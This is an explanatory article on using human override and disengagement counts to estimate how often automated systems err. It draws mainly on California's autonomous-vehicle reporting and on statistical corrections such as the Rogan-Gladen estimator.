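# Human override rates as a measure of prediction error in autonomous driving and other safety-relevant systems

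## What an override is, and why it is counted

An override is a human act that replaces, stops or reverses what an automated system predicted or was doing. Examples include a safety driver taking the wheel of a self-driving test car and a doctor dismissing a software warning about a prescription. Computers can log most overrides with little effort, so counting them could serve as an easy way to estimate how many mistakes the system makes. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how often people catch the system's mistakes and how often they step in when it hasn't made one.

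A takeover does not prove that the software made an error. Sometime between September 2014 and November 2016, a prototype from Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, was driving itself at an intersection in Mountain View, California, when a pedestrian started to cross. The software decided to yield but did not stop the car. The test driver took control as a precaution and braked, and a vehicle that was changing lanes behind ran into the back of the prototype. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues reconstructed the episode from the company's reports to the state, where the logged cause was either a "recklessly behaving road user" or "incorrect behavior prediction", which are very different causes. They blame the car's perception software, which they think read the changing scene too late, but they had only written logs and little public information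 about the design to go on. The car might have stopped a moment later if the driver had not intervened.

A *prediction*, in the broad sense, is any output that can turn out right or wrong, such as that a shape is a cyclist, that a patient will react badly to a drug, or that a defendant will miss a court date. Driving engineers use the word more narrowly. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, separates perception (registering the relevant objects nearby), prediction (forecasting what those objects will do) and planning (choosing a lawful path that avoids a collision). A mistake at any of these stages is a wrong prediction in the broad sense.

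Analysts check each prediction against a *reference label*, the judgement they treat as correct for that case, which usually comes from expert review or a later outcome. The *error rate* (e) is the share of predictions that are wrong by that label. The *override rate* (r) is the number of overrides divided by the number of opportunities to override, which may be predictions, alerts, trips or miles. Overrides per mile and errors per prediction are in different units, so comparing them requires knowing how many predictions the car makes per mile.

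### Who overrides, and what they can see

A *disengagement* occurs when the driver or the system switches off a vehicle's autonomous mode, and a *takeover* is a disengagement in which a person in the vehicle assumes control. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) uses "disengagement" to mean a safety driver taking control because of a technology failure or other concern. In test cars, the driver can see the road and feel the car move, and usually acts without being prompted. Khan and colleagues found that drivers initiated about 86% of the disengagements that companies reported to California for 2022 and 2023. Many of these were cautionary, since the drivers had instructions to disengage if they had any doubt.

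Owners of ordinary cars take over for even more reasons. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers whose cars steered and controlled speed under their supervision. They then removed unclear cases and those where the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206. These exclusions removed more than six in ten takeovers before any assessment of whether the system had erred. In 65.6% of the remaining takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to brake or steer while the assistance was still on. The logged disengagement therefore tends to come after the driver's decision, so an analyst looking for the cause has to examine what happened before it.

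Some overrides begin with a request from the car. Banerjee and colleagues reproduce a Volkswagen log entry from November 2014 that records a "Takeover-Request" and lists the reason as a watchdog error. A watchdog is a routine that raises an alarm when another part of the computer stops responding. In such a case the car detects the fault and the driver complies with the request, perhaps without seeing anything odd on the road. Google's first report to California, which covered September 2014 to November 2015 according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, included many such requests. According to a tally in *Why Self-Driving Cars Fail*, by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, the technology handed control to the driver 272 times and the driver chose to intervene 69 times. The driver's own judgement was therefore behind about one in five of these disengagements, compared with 86% in 2022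 and 2023. The two figures come from different companies with different reporting habits, so they don't show a trend, but they do show that the share can differ widely. A pooled total, such as Google's 341, hides that share.

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take the wheel, so human help comes through *remote assistance*, which is advice or answers from a person elsewhere who normally does not steer. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend. When the car encounters a confusing situation, it contacts an agent for more information about its surroundings, and the agent sees the question and the camera views. According to a company letter quoted by Futurism, the software can use or reject the advice, so an answer that contradicts the car's own reading becomes an override only if the car acts on it. The agent does not watch the rest of the trip. Waymo (2026) reported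 about 70 agents on duty at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week. If the software makes a mistake with full confidence, it does not send a question, so no agent learns of the mistake.

The agent can also be the one who is wrong. In Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car stopped near a school bus and asked a remote agent in Michigan whether this was "a school bus with active signals". The agent replied "No", and the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, found that the car then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hit. The car was right to stop, but an analyst who counted every such answer as a correction would attribute the agent's mistake to the car.

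Outside driving, the person often sees the prediction itself. For example, hospital software warns a clinician that two drugs may interact, and the clinician reads the warning and prescribes them anyway. The clinician has the patient and the chart at hand, and may have information that the software lacks, such as that this patient has taken both drugs for years. But the clinician cannot yet see whether the drugs will harm the patient, which would show whether the warning was right. Overrides are easy to count here because each alert gets one response.

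An appeal is slower and involves two people. For example, an automated filter suspends a user's account, the user objects, and a reviewer restores it, perhaps weeks later. The user knows the facts of the case but sees only the decision, while the reviewer, who performs the override, sees the file. Successful appeals come only from people who were harmed by a decision and complained, so they don't include cases where the filter failed to suspend a fraudulent account.

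### Drivers judge the driving

A clinician's position differs from a driver's because the driver responds to what the car does and has at best a partial view of the predictions behind it.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) describes a hypothetical case in which the car detects a pedestrian on the sidewalk near a crosswalk and begins to slow. The operator judges that the pedestrian does not intend to cross, disengages and resumes speed. The operator objected to the slowing. If the car had made the same wrong forecast while already braking for a red light, the braking would have looked normal and the operator would not have intervened. The same applies to an example in Consumer Watchdog's summary, in which a car senses overhanging branches as an obstacle. The driver steps in if the car brakes for a phantom obstacle across the lane, but the override log does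 not record the error if the obstacle appears beside the lane and the car's path stays the same.

Wang and Zhou have some direct evidence that drivers take over in response to the car's motion. They fitted a model to how drivers braked after taking over, then applied it to the assisted driving just before. The model used looming, the speed at which the car closes on the vehicle ahead relative to the distance left. A takeover was more likely when the assisted car let the gap close more sharply than the modelled driver would have. This is an association and covers only car-following, but we would expect it if people supervise how the car drives rather than the software's internal estimates.

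One override can also correspond to many errors. A Nissan log entry from May 2016, collected by Banerjee and colleagues, records that "the AV didn't see the lead vehicle" and that the driver disengaged. If software of this kind updates its picture of the road, say, ten times a second and misses the vehicle for three seconds, it makes thirty wrong detections, and every forecast and plan that relies on them is wrong too, but the driver takes over only once. Analysts can reasonably count the whole episode as one error, but they then have to divide the error-free driving into episodes too, so that the error rate has a denominator.

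### What a random audit costs

The direct way to estimate an error rate is to draw predictions at random and have qualified people judge each one. This takes a lot of work, because a reviewer has to go through the recording, work out what the system could have known at the time and decide what the right answer was. After a takeover, the recording may not show the right answer, because the person's action changed what happened next. To deal with this, Waymo uses *counterfactual replay*, a simulation of what the vehicle would have done had the person not taken over. Schwall and colleagues call the results "informative, but not definitive".

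The larger expense is the number of reviews. To estimate an error rate e to within a margin h, with 95% confidence, a random sample needs roughly

n = 1.96² × e × (1 − e) / h²

cases, where 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of an estimate that gives 95% coverage. For an error rate of 1% and a margin of 0.2 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002², or about 9,500 reviews. Around 95 of them will turn up an error. At an assumed five minutes each the job takes some 790 hours, nearly all of it spent confirming that the system was right.

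Rarer errors require far larger samples. If one prediction in 10,000 is wrong and the margin of error is still a fifth of the rate, the sample grows to about 960,000 reviews, or 80,000 hours. The events that matter most in driving are rarer still. Over 6.1 million miles in Arizona, Schwall and colleagues counted 47 contacts between a Waymo car and something else, 20 of them real and 27 in simulation only, or about one in 130,000 miles. Estimating that rate to within a fifth from a random sample of single miles would take more than 12 million miles, twice what the cars had driven. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give one death in ten billion miles as an example of a likely safety target. Showing such a rate with 95% confidence from driving alone would take about 30 billion miles without a death.

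### Right or wrong, overridden or not

Every prediction that a person could have overridden falls into one of four cells. The counts below are invented and cover 10,000 predictions, 100 of which are wrong.

| | Overridden | Not overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction wrong** | 60 (caught errors) | 40 (missed errors) | 100 |
| **Prediction right** | 198 (unneeded overrides) | 9,702 (rightly left alone) | 9,900 |
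| **Total** | 258 | 9,742 | 10,000 |

The *detection rate* (d), called sensitivity in medical testing, is the share of wrong predictions that people override, here 60 in 100. The *unneeded-override rate* (f) is the share of correct predictions that people override, here 198 in 9,900, or 2%. Both rates depend on the supervisors and their circumstances at least as much as on the machine. For example, a tired driver has a lower d, and a driver under orders to take no chances has a higher f.

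An override log records the 258 overrides and, if someone counted the opportunities to override, the total of 10,000. It does not show which of the 258 overrides were responses to actual errors, or which of the 9,742 cases without an override were the 40 missed errors. In this example, the override rate is more than two and a half times the error rate, even though people missed two in five errors.

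Even so, there are good reasons to count overrides. The log grows as the cars drive and covers every supervised mile, whereas an audit covers a sample and its results arrive weeks later. Each override also reflects the judgement of someone who was there. Waymo's test operators do not navigate or steer while the software drives, and Schwall and colleagues write that they are trained to monitor the system and be ready to take control. They can see details that the recording may miss, such as a pedestrian's face. Some machine-learning teams rely on much weaker measures. For *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring*, Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi (2022) interviewed 13 practitioners, one of whom used drift in a model's predictions "as a proxy for model performance". Drift is only a change in the pattern of outputs and includes no human judgement of any of them.

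Overrides are most useful for helping experts choose which cases to review. In the invented example, a team finds 60 errors by reviewing all 258 overrides, but would need to review about 6,000 randomly drawn cases to find as many. Companies have used overrides this way from early on. In its 2016 report to California, Waymo described a system that automatically records the circumstances of every discretionary takeover and flags them for review together with the driver's comments. Fortune (2016) reported that Google replayed safety takeovers in its simulator and, where the software would have decided wrongly, tested a fix over many simulated miles before any car drove with it. By 2020 Waymo was adding each disengagement to a library of scenarios for testing later versions of the software. Even Zhao and colleagues, who reject disengagement trends as a basis for safety claims, consider forecasts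 of them valuable for planning.

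## How overrides are counted in autonomous driving

The best-known figures on how often people override self-driving cars come from California. From 2014 until April 28, 2026, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required every company that tested such cars on public roads to report its disengagements once a year. Reporters and campaigners used the reports to compare companies by miles per disengagement. Errors can enter that figure between the event in the car and the published number.

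### From the car to the published figure

Suppose a test car drifts toward a double-parked van and the safety driver takes the wheel. The car's computer logs when autonomous mode went off, and the sensor recordings cover the seconds before and after. The driver may add a comment. Company staff later review the record and decide whether the law requires them to report the takeover, and the public never sees the ones they leave out.

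If a company decides that a disengagement is reportable, it enters it on a state form. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a section of the California Code of Regulations, required companies to give the type of road, a plain-language description of the cause, whether a driver was on board, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated the disengagement. Companies also listed the miles each vehicle drove in autonomous mode each month. Dividing these miles by the number of disengagements gives miles per disengagement, so a higher number means fewer disengagements for the distance driven.

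The reporting year ran from December 1 to November 30, and reports were due on January 1. The California DMV announced the last edition on February 20, 2026, so the takeover beside the van would have become public almost 15 months after it happened. The company would probably have updated the software several times by then.

On the form, companies reported the road type for each disengagement but didn't break down their miles by road type, so analysts can count freeway disengagements but can't calculate the number per freeway mile.

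### What counted as a disengagement

Under the legal definition, a company had to report a deactivation of autonomous mode in two cases. The first was "when a failure of the autonomous technology is detected". The second was when safe operation required the test driver to switch the system off and take control immediately or, for a car with nobody at the wheel, when the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required the deactivation.

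A driver who takes the wheel to park at the depot after a shift has clearly not made a reportable disengagement, but a cautious takeover is harder to classify. The driver beside the van had perhaps a second to decide, probably had instructions to take over whenever in doubt, and would say that safety required it. An engineer who later runs a counterfactual replay may find that the car would have passed the van with room to spare. The definition does not specify whose judgement counts, or whether the company may wait for the replay before deciding. The word "detected" is also ambiguous, because an engineer may find a fault in the log a week after the car failed to notice it.

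Whether a company counts takeovers that replays suggest were unnecessary can change its reported rate a lot. Suppose a company's drivers took over 200 times out of concern for safety in a million miles, and replays suggest that 150 of those takeovers were unnecessary. The company has 5,000 miles per disengagement if it reports all 200, but 20,000 if it reports only the other 50. Someone reading the published total couldn't tell which rule the company had applied.

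In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules, the California DMV wrote that companies had to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". This description is broader than the text of the requirement. Some precautionary takeovers fit the definition, but routine ones fit neither branch of it. If the DMV read its own rule this loosely, companies may well have read it in different ways.

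### The last edition

Companies reported more than 9 million test miles for December 2024 to November 2025. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* uses the DMV's data on Waymo, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, and Nuro, which supplies the self-driving technology for a planned Uber service.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
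|---|---|---|---|
| **Zoox** | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| **Waymo** | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| **Nuro** | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The DMV warned readers that the disengagement reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". Taken at face value, they show that Zoox's cars went three times as far between disengagements as Waymo's and 94 times as far as Nuro's.

Zoox's figure is uncertain partly because it is based on only 20 disengagements. If disengagements happen independently of each other, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run average is about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement. That whole range is above Waymo's figure, so the gap between the two companies is probably not due to chance, but software quality may explain little of it.

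Differences in test routes could make one company's software look almost five times better than another's, even if the software is identical. Suppose both companies' cars need a human takeover, or disengagement, every 50,000 miles on freeways and every 5,000 miles downtown. One company does 90% of its testing on freeways and the other does 90% downtown. In 100,000 miles, the first would have about 4 disengagements and the second about 18, or roughly 26,000 and 5,500 miles per disengagement. Nobody outside the companies could correct for this, because the reports don't split the miles by road type.

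The purpose of the testing also affects how often a car needs help, but the reporting form had no field for it. A car that repeats familiar streets will need less help than one being tested in construction zones or with new software. Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Consumer Watchdog presents this as a sign that the technology isn't ready, which may be right. However, Nuro is also preparing a new robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, and a switch to different vehicles or harder streets could have produced the same fall.

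The reports also left out cars in regular service, because companies did not have to report disengagements when driving under a deployment permit, which they need to charge the public for rides. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a legislative hearing, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, just over half of them with passengers. Waymo's entry in the table covers 3.3 million miles. A company normally opens its service where its cars already drive well and keeps testing where they don't. The easier miles then drop out of the reports, so the published disengagement rate can rise even when the cars are improving.

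Companies didn't have to report testing on private roads, in other states or in simulation. They also didn't have to report tests of systems that require the driver to watch the road at all times (those below Level 3 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International). Tests of supervised driver-assistance software therefore never appeared in the reports, even if testers took over every few miles.

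The total mileage can also mislead because it includes driverless cars, which have no safety driver who could take over. By the Assembly's count, these cars drove about 4.192 million of the 9 million test miles. CollisionWeek's *California Reported Total Autonomous Test Vehicle Mileage Down by Half* (2025) gives 552,895 driverless miles for the year before. The miles in the table above add up to 4.7 million, close to the total without the driverless miles, so they seem to cover only cars with a safety driver. Dividing the year's takeovers by all 9 million miles would nearly halve the takeover rate.

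### Who initiates a disengagement

The share of disengagements that drivers initiate ranges from about 20% in Google's first report to 86% across companies in 2022 and 2023. Much of this gap could come from differences in which companies each sample includes.

A pooled share gives each disengagement the same weight, so the company with the most disengagements influences it most. In the last edition, Nuro drove 3% of the three companies' combined miles but had 56% of their disengagements. If drivers initiated all of Waymo's and Zoox's disengagements and nine in ten of Nuro's, their share of the total would be 94%. If they initiated only two in ten of Nuro's instead, it would be 55%. Adding or dropping one company can therefore change the result by tens of percentage points even if drivers behave the same way.

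Disengagement counts also depend on company practice. A system with frequent self-checks will hand over control more often, and a company that tells its drivers to take over whenever in doubt will report more driver-initiated disengagements. The form also asked which party initiated the disengagement, which is hard to decide when a warning sounds and the driver grabs the wheel at nearly the same moment. One company might attribute this to the technology and another to the driver.

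Analysts estimating prediction errors have to separate out the unprompted takeovers, because only those reflect a person's judgement of how the car was driving.

### The argument over publishing the counts

Consumer groups valued the reports because companies were testing on public streets, and a crash count leaves out the occasions when a driver prevented a crash. Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* used the reports to argue that the cars still needed a person who could take control. Outside researchers such as Banerjee and colleagues also studied the reports' written descriptions. In 2024 the California Legislature passed *CA AB3061*, which would have required companies to report disengagements by deployed cars as well as test cars, starting in July 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

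Reporters were more ambivalent. Hawkins headlined an article *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, but its subheading called the reports a reminder of "how little we have to measure the success of autonomous vehicles".

The companies objected that drivers often disengage for routine or discretionary reasons unrelated to any failure. They told the DMV that disengagements had the weakest connection to safety of the measures under discussion. Consumer Watchdog's own release partly supports the complaint that people misread the numbers. Consumer Watchdog wrote in the headline that Nuro "could not go 700 miles without human intervention", although 646 miles is an average and some stretches must have been longer. It also described Nuro's disengagements as human takeovers and Waymo's as the computer disengaging, although both figures come from the same kind of count.

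These are good arguments against ranking companies, but weaker ones for ending the reports. The DMV could have asked companies to state the reason for every takeover and to split their miles by road type, which would have dealt with much of the problem. In the cautious takeovers that the companies wanted to leave out, the person watching the car thought, sometimes correctly, that it was about to make a mistake.

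The California DMV sided with the companies. It published draft rules in April 2025 and received many comments, noting that the industry was "collectively opposed to expanding disengagement reporting". Later, in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, it backed replacing disengagement reports with reports of system failures. In its final explanation, the department said it "no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful metric" of safety performance. When the rules took effect, the head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association praised them as a "clear, workable path", according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*.

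### What California counts now

The rules of April 28, 2026 replaced the annual report with several narrower ones.

| Measure | What companies must report | Cars covered |
|---|---|---|
| **System failure** | A person takes over because a malfunction stops the system from driving reliably on a sustained basis | Test cars with a driver; deployed Level 3 cars |
| **Immobilization** | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and can't continue, so that someone must retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless test cars; deployed driverless cars |
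| **Braking event** | The car sheds at least 3 metres per second of speed, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Test cars, with or without a driver |
| **Crash** | Any crash that federal rules make reportable | All |
| **Notice of noncompliance** | A police officer alleges a traffic violation | All |
| **Miles traveled** | Miles driven, with no threshold | All |

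The new system-failure report is the closest to the old disengagement report, but it covers much less. Suppose a car with no faulty parts wrongly predicts that a cyclist will wait, and the driver brakes. The old definition would cover this if safety required the takeover. Under the new one, the company has to decide whether a single bad prediction is a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably "on a sustained basis", and many companies could reasonably decide that it isn't. Companies still have discretion, but they now judge whether a malfunction caused the takeover instead of whether safety required it. The count will probably be a cleaner record of breakdowns, but it will include fewer cases where a driver overrode a working system.

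Counting hard-braking events is useful for cars with nobody on board, because it doesn't depend on a person stepping in. The threshold is a drop in speed of about 7 mph, at a deceleration of roughly half the force of gravity. The Assembly's paper gives some background for the choice. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the self-driving crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, and the robotaxi company Cruise recalled its software after a federal investigation into hard braking. But a car may brake hard for a child who runs into the road or for an obstacle that doesn't exist. The DMV dropped a proposal that companies describe what contributed to each event, because this would have taken too much manual work. Companies instead report the type of object the system recognized, so if the car mistook a shadow for a pedestrian, the entry will list a pedestrian.

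The DMV also restricted the report to roads with higher speed limits, because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there and because it worried that counting harmless manoeuvres would mislead the public. This excludes streets with a 25 mph limit, where cars often have to predict what pedestrians will do. Braking events in deployed cars aren't reported at all.

The California DMV's immobilization reports cover incidents that the agency previously knew about only from social media and news coverage, according to the Assembly's paper. Waymo cars stopped in San Francisco's streets when a power cut in December 2025 knocked out traffic lights. The DMV's *Vehicle Immobilization Reporting Template* has fields for how long the car was stopped, what staff tried before a person moved it, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on rail tracks. The SFMTA, San Francisco's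 transport agency, supported the added detail. These counts also need interpretation, because activists immobilized some cars in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

Companies had 120 days to prepare. According to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), monthly reports were to start on August 26, 2026, with the first quarterly reports on deployed cars due by September 30. The DMV does not appear to have published any figures from these reports by early October. The last disengagement reports end on November 30, 2025, so the state seems to have collected no regular data on takeovers for almost nine months. The new figures also won't continue the old series. If a company reported 174 disengagements last year and reports 10 system failures next year, an analyst could conclude almost nothing about whether its cars had improved.

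### Driverless fleets and remote help

In a driverless service, the nearest equivalent to a takeover is a remote-assistance session, and none of the new California reports counts these. The immobilization report covers only cases where the car can't continue and someone has to retrieve it or drive it. It doesn't count a car that stops at a confusing junction, gets remote help and drives on, even if this happens several times on one trip.

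On February 3, 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) how often their remote staff step in. All seven refused to disclose the frequency, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* by Markey's office. The document is based on the companies' replies to 14 questions and some follow-up correspondence, and it concludes that frequent remote help would undermine their claims about autonomy.

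A high number of remote-assistance sessions does not by itself show that a company's cars make many mistakes. A company could program its cars to request help even when uncertainty is slight, and those cars might make fewer mistakes than cars that rarely request it. An analyst would need to know the number of sessions per mile, how often the remote agent disagreed with the car's plan, and which of them was right in those cases. This analysis cannot begin without the session count, which the companies withheld.

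Waymo's staffing puts a rough upper limit on how much help its agents can give. With about 70 agents on duty at any one time and more than 400,000 rides a week, the company has at most about 1.8 minutes of agent time per ride, even if agents never pause between requests. This doesn't limit the number of requests, because an average of 30 seconds per ride could come from one five-minute session every ten rides or from several short requests on each ride.

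The type of help also varies. Most companies told Markey that their remote staff do not steer or brake, but Tesla's can drive the car remotely at up to 10 mph. In California, the immobilization rule would require a report if a car stopped in a traffic lane had to be driven remotely, but not if the agent only typed an answer. The same problem could therefore appear in one company's statistics and not in another's, depending on how each solved it.

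Delay makes it harder to tell who made a mistake. Waymo reported an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those overseas, who make up half of its remote workforce. At 30 mph, a car travels about 11 feet in 250 milliseconds. So an agent's answer may be correct for the image on the screen but out of date when it reaches the car. Every company assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin school bus case shows that a car can follow a wrong answer. To identify whose error it was, a reviewer would need the times of both the image and the answer.

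For now, most public data on driverless services consists of crash reports. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 so far in 2026. The fleet also grew, so the totals don't show whether the cars became less safe. In 82 of the 2026 crashes, the Waymo was stationary. The other driver was probably at fault in many of those, but a car that stops in a bad place may have made an error too.

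### When a crash follows a takeover

If a driver takes over moments before a crash, whoever counts crashes must decide whether to attribute it to the automated system. In its safety statistics, Tesla attributes a crash to Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, if Autopilot was on at any time in the five seconds before impact. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, uses a thirty-second window to determine which crashes companies must report.

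At 65 mph, a car travels about 480 feet in Tesla's five-second window and more than half a mile in NHTSA's 30-second window. The shorter window will miss some crashes that the system helped cause. If an assisted car heads into a lane that is about to end and the driver takes over eight seconds before hitting the barrier, Tesla doesn't count the crash, though the system may have created the danger. NHTSA's window will include some crashes that the system didn't help cause, such as when a driver switches it off to leave the freeway and hits another car on the ramp 25 seconds later. NHTSA can include too many crashes because it collects them for further examination. A company that publishes a crash rate doesn't have that second step, and a short window makes the rate lower. If companies published the time between disengagement and impact for every crash, analysts could choose their own cutoff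 and see how much it changed the result.

Autopilot had switched off just before some crashes, and in 2022 safety advocates accused Tesla of trying to avoid liability. Phil Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, gave a more ordinary explanation in Streetsblog California's *Fed AV Crash Report Underscores How Little We Know About Robocar Safety* (2022). Engineers normally program some functions, such as cruise control, to switch off a split second before a collision, while others, such as automatic emergency braking, stay on. Either way, a switch-off this late falls inside both counting windows, so both counts would still include the crash. It would affect a count only if the rule required the system to be on at the moment of impact.

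A crash in California shows why such a rule would be bad. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. According to the Assembly's paper, small rounding errors caused a diagnostic check to report a mismatch in the car's location data, and the driving system shut itself down. The shutdown caused the crash, and the car hit the sign within 2.5 seconds, while the system was off.

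## From an override rate to an error rate

Even if a company recorded every override correctly and knew how many predictions people could have overridden, its override rate (r) would not be an error rate (e). To convert r into e, an analyst also needs the detection rate (d), which is the share of wrong predictions that people override, and the unneeded-override rate (f), which is the share of correct predictions that people override.

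### The formula and its inversion

Wrong predictions make up a share e of the total, and people override a share d of them, so caught errors amount to e × d of all predictions. Correct predictions make up the other 1 − e, and people override a share f of those. Adding the two gives

r = e·d + (1 − e)·f

Suppose a system makes 100,000 predictions and 1% of them are wrong. Its supervisors catch 60% of the errors and override 0.5% of the correct predictions. They make 600 justified overrides on the 1,000 wrong predictions and 495 unneeded ones on the 99,000 correct predictions. The total is 1,095, so the override rate r is 1.095%.

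An analyst usually has r and wants e. The formula can also take the form r = f + e·(d − f), and from there it is a matter of subtracting f and dividing:

e = (r − f) / (d − f)

In the example, the error rate is (1.095% − 0.5%) / (60% − 0.5%), or 0.595% / 59.5%, which is 1%. The subtraction removes the overrides people would have made even if every prediction had been right, and the division corrects for the errors they missed.

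This correction comes from epidemiology. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and worked out the adjustment. An override corresponds to a positive test, and a wrong prediction corresponds to a case of the disease. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the adjustment to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In a separate validation study, the test had detected 94.1% of infections and wrongly flagged 3.1% of uninfected people. With those values, the estimated share with HIV drops to 2.4%, so more than half of the positive results were probably false. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger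 than the estimate, mainly because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV.

Researchers now use the same formula when one language model grades another's answers. Approvals by the grading model, or judge, take the place of overrides, and the formula estimates the share of answers that are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that approves 90% of correct answers but also 30% of wrong ones. Its approval rate equals the true accuracy only when that accuracy is 75%. The approval rate overstates lower accuracies and understates higher ones.

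Override rates also have a crossing point, where r equals the true error rate. It is at e = f / (1 − d + f), which is about 1.23% in the example. r looks like a good estimate only because the true error rate of 1% is close to that point. People missed 400 errors and made 495 unneeded overrides, which nearly cancel. With the same d and f, if 0.1% of predictions were wrong, r would be 0.56%, more than five times the true rate. If 5% were wrong, r would be about 3.5%, well below the true rate.

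### One count, three unknowns

The inversion needs d and f, and an override log contains neither. A count of 1,095 overrides in 100,000 predictions fits all of these systems:

| Wrong predictions | Caught errors | Missed errors | Unneeded overrides | d | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 1,005 | 90% | 1.01% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 495 | 60% | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 95 | 10% | 0.11% |

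The error rate in the bottom row is a hundred times the one in the top row. Statisticians call this an identification problem. There is one equation with three unknowns, so many combinations of values fit equally well. Collecting more of the same data would give a more precise value of r, but all three rows would still fit it.

A rough idea of f is not enough either. Suppose the company is sure that d is 60% but knows only that f lies between 0.2% and 0.8%. Its estimate of e then ranges from about 1.5% at the lowest f to 0.5% at the highest. Uncertainty about d affects the estimate less. If f is exactly 0.5% and d is anywhere from 50% to 70%, e lies between about 1.2% and 0.9%. Uncertainty about f matters more because correct predictions outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so a tiny change in how often people override correct predictions adds or removes hundreds of overrides.

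The formula rules out some guesses about d and f. The override rate is an average of the two, weighted by the shares of wrong and correct predictions, so it must lie between them. If the company guessed that f was 1.2%, the estimate of e would be about −0.2%, which is impossible. Edwards and colleagues point out that a negative estimate can mean that the assumed values are wrong or that the validation data came from a population too different from the one under study. It can also occur by chance when the true rate is close to zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often pairs of peer-review comments are similar, sets negative estimates to zero. That is reasonable for reporting, but an analyst should still want to know why the estimate was negative.

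If d equals f, the calculation divides by zero. People would then override right and wrong predictions equally often, so r would be the same whatever the error rate. Rogan and Gladen held that a procedure counts as a test only if it detects disease better than chance, and the equivalent condition for supervisors is that d is greater than f.

Measuring d and f directly can require more human labels than it saves. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight language models grade each other's answers to a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They compared the number of human labels needed to calibrate each judge with the number needed to check randomly chosen answers to the same precision. Calibration needed fewer labels in only 6 of 56 pairings, and in none on a second set of questions, which included images.

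In the override example, too, estimating the error rate from overrides takes more labelling than a random audit. A random audit needs about 9,500 reviews to estimate an error rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points. By Choi and colleagues' formula, estimating d and f well enough to match this would take about 15,000 labelled cases, even with an unlimited override log. Roughly 1,000 of those would have to be wrong predictions, and finding that many at a 1% error rate would mean reviewing about 100,000 random cases. The errors in the override log can't be used to estimate d, because people caught all of them. Designs that sample overridden and other cases separately can do better.

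### Reviewing only the overrides

Many companies already review their overrides, which can establish a minimum error rate. In the example, experts would review the 1,095 overrides and find that 600 of the predictions were wrong. If they judge correctly, at least 600 of the 100,000 predictions were wrong, so the error rate e is at least 0.6%.

This lower bound needs no assumption about d or f. But the review gives no useful upper bound, because nobody has looked at the other 98,905 predictions. The findings would be the same if all of those were right or all of them were wrong, so the error rate could be anything from 0.6% to 99.5%. Choi and colleagues derive bounds of this kind for partly reviewed data and distinguish them from confidence intervals, which describe chance variation in a random sample and shrink as reviewers look at more randomly chosen cases. Reviewing overrides can't narrow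 the bounds here any further, because reviewers have already looked at all of them.

The review does nearly settle f, which caused most of the trouble before. Experts have found 495 unneeded overrides. Whether there were 600 errors in total or 10,000, the number of correct predictions lies between 90,000 and 99,400, so f lies between 0.50% and 0.55%. All the remaining doubt is about d, and the formula reduces to

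e = 0.6% / d

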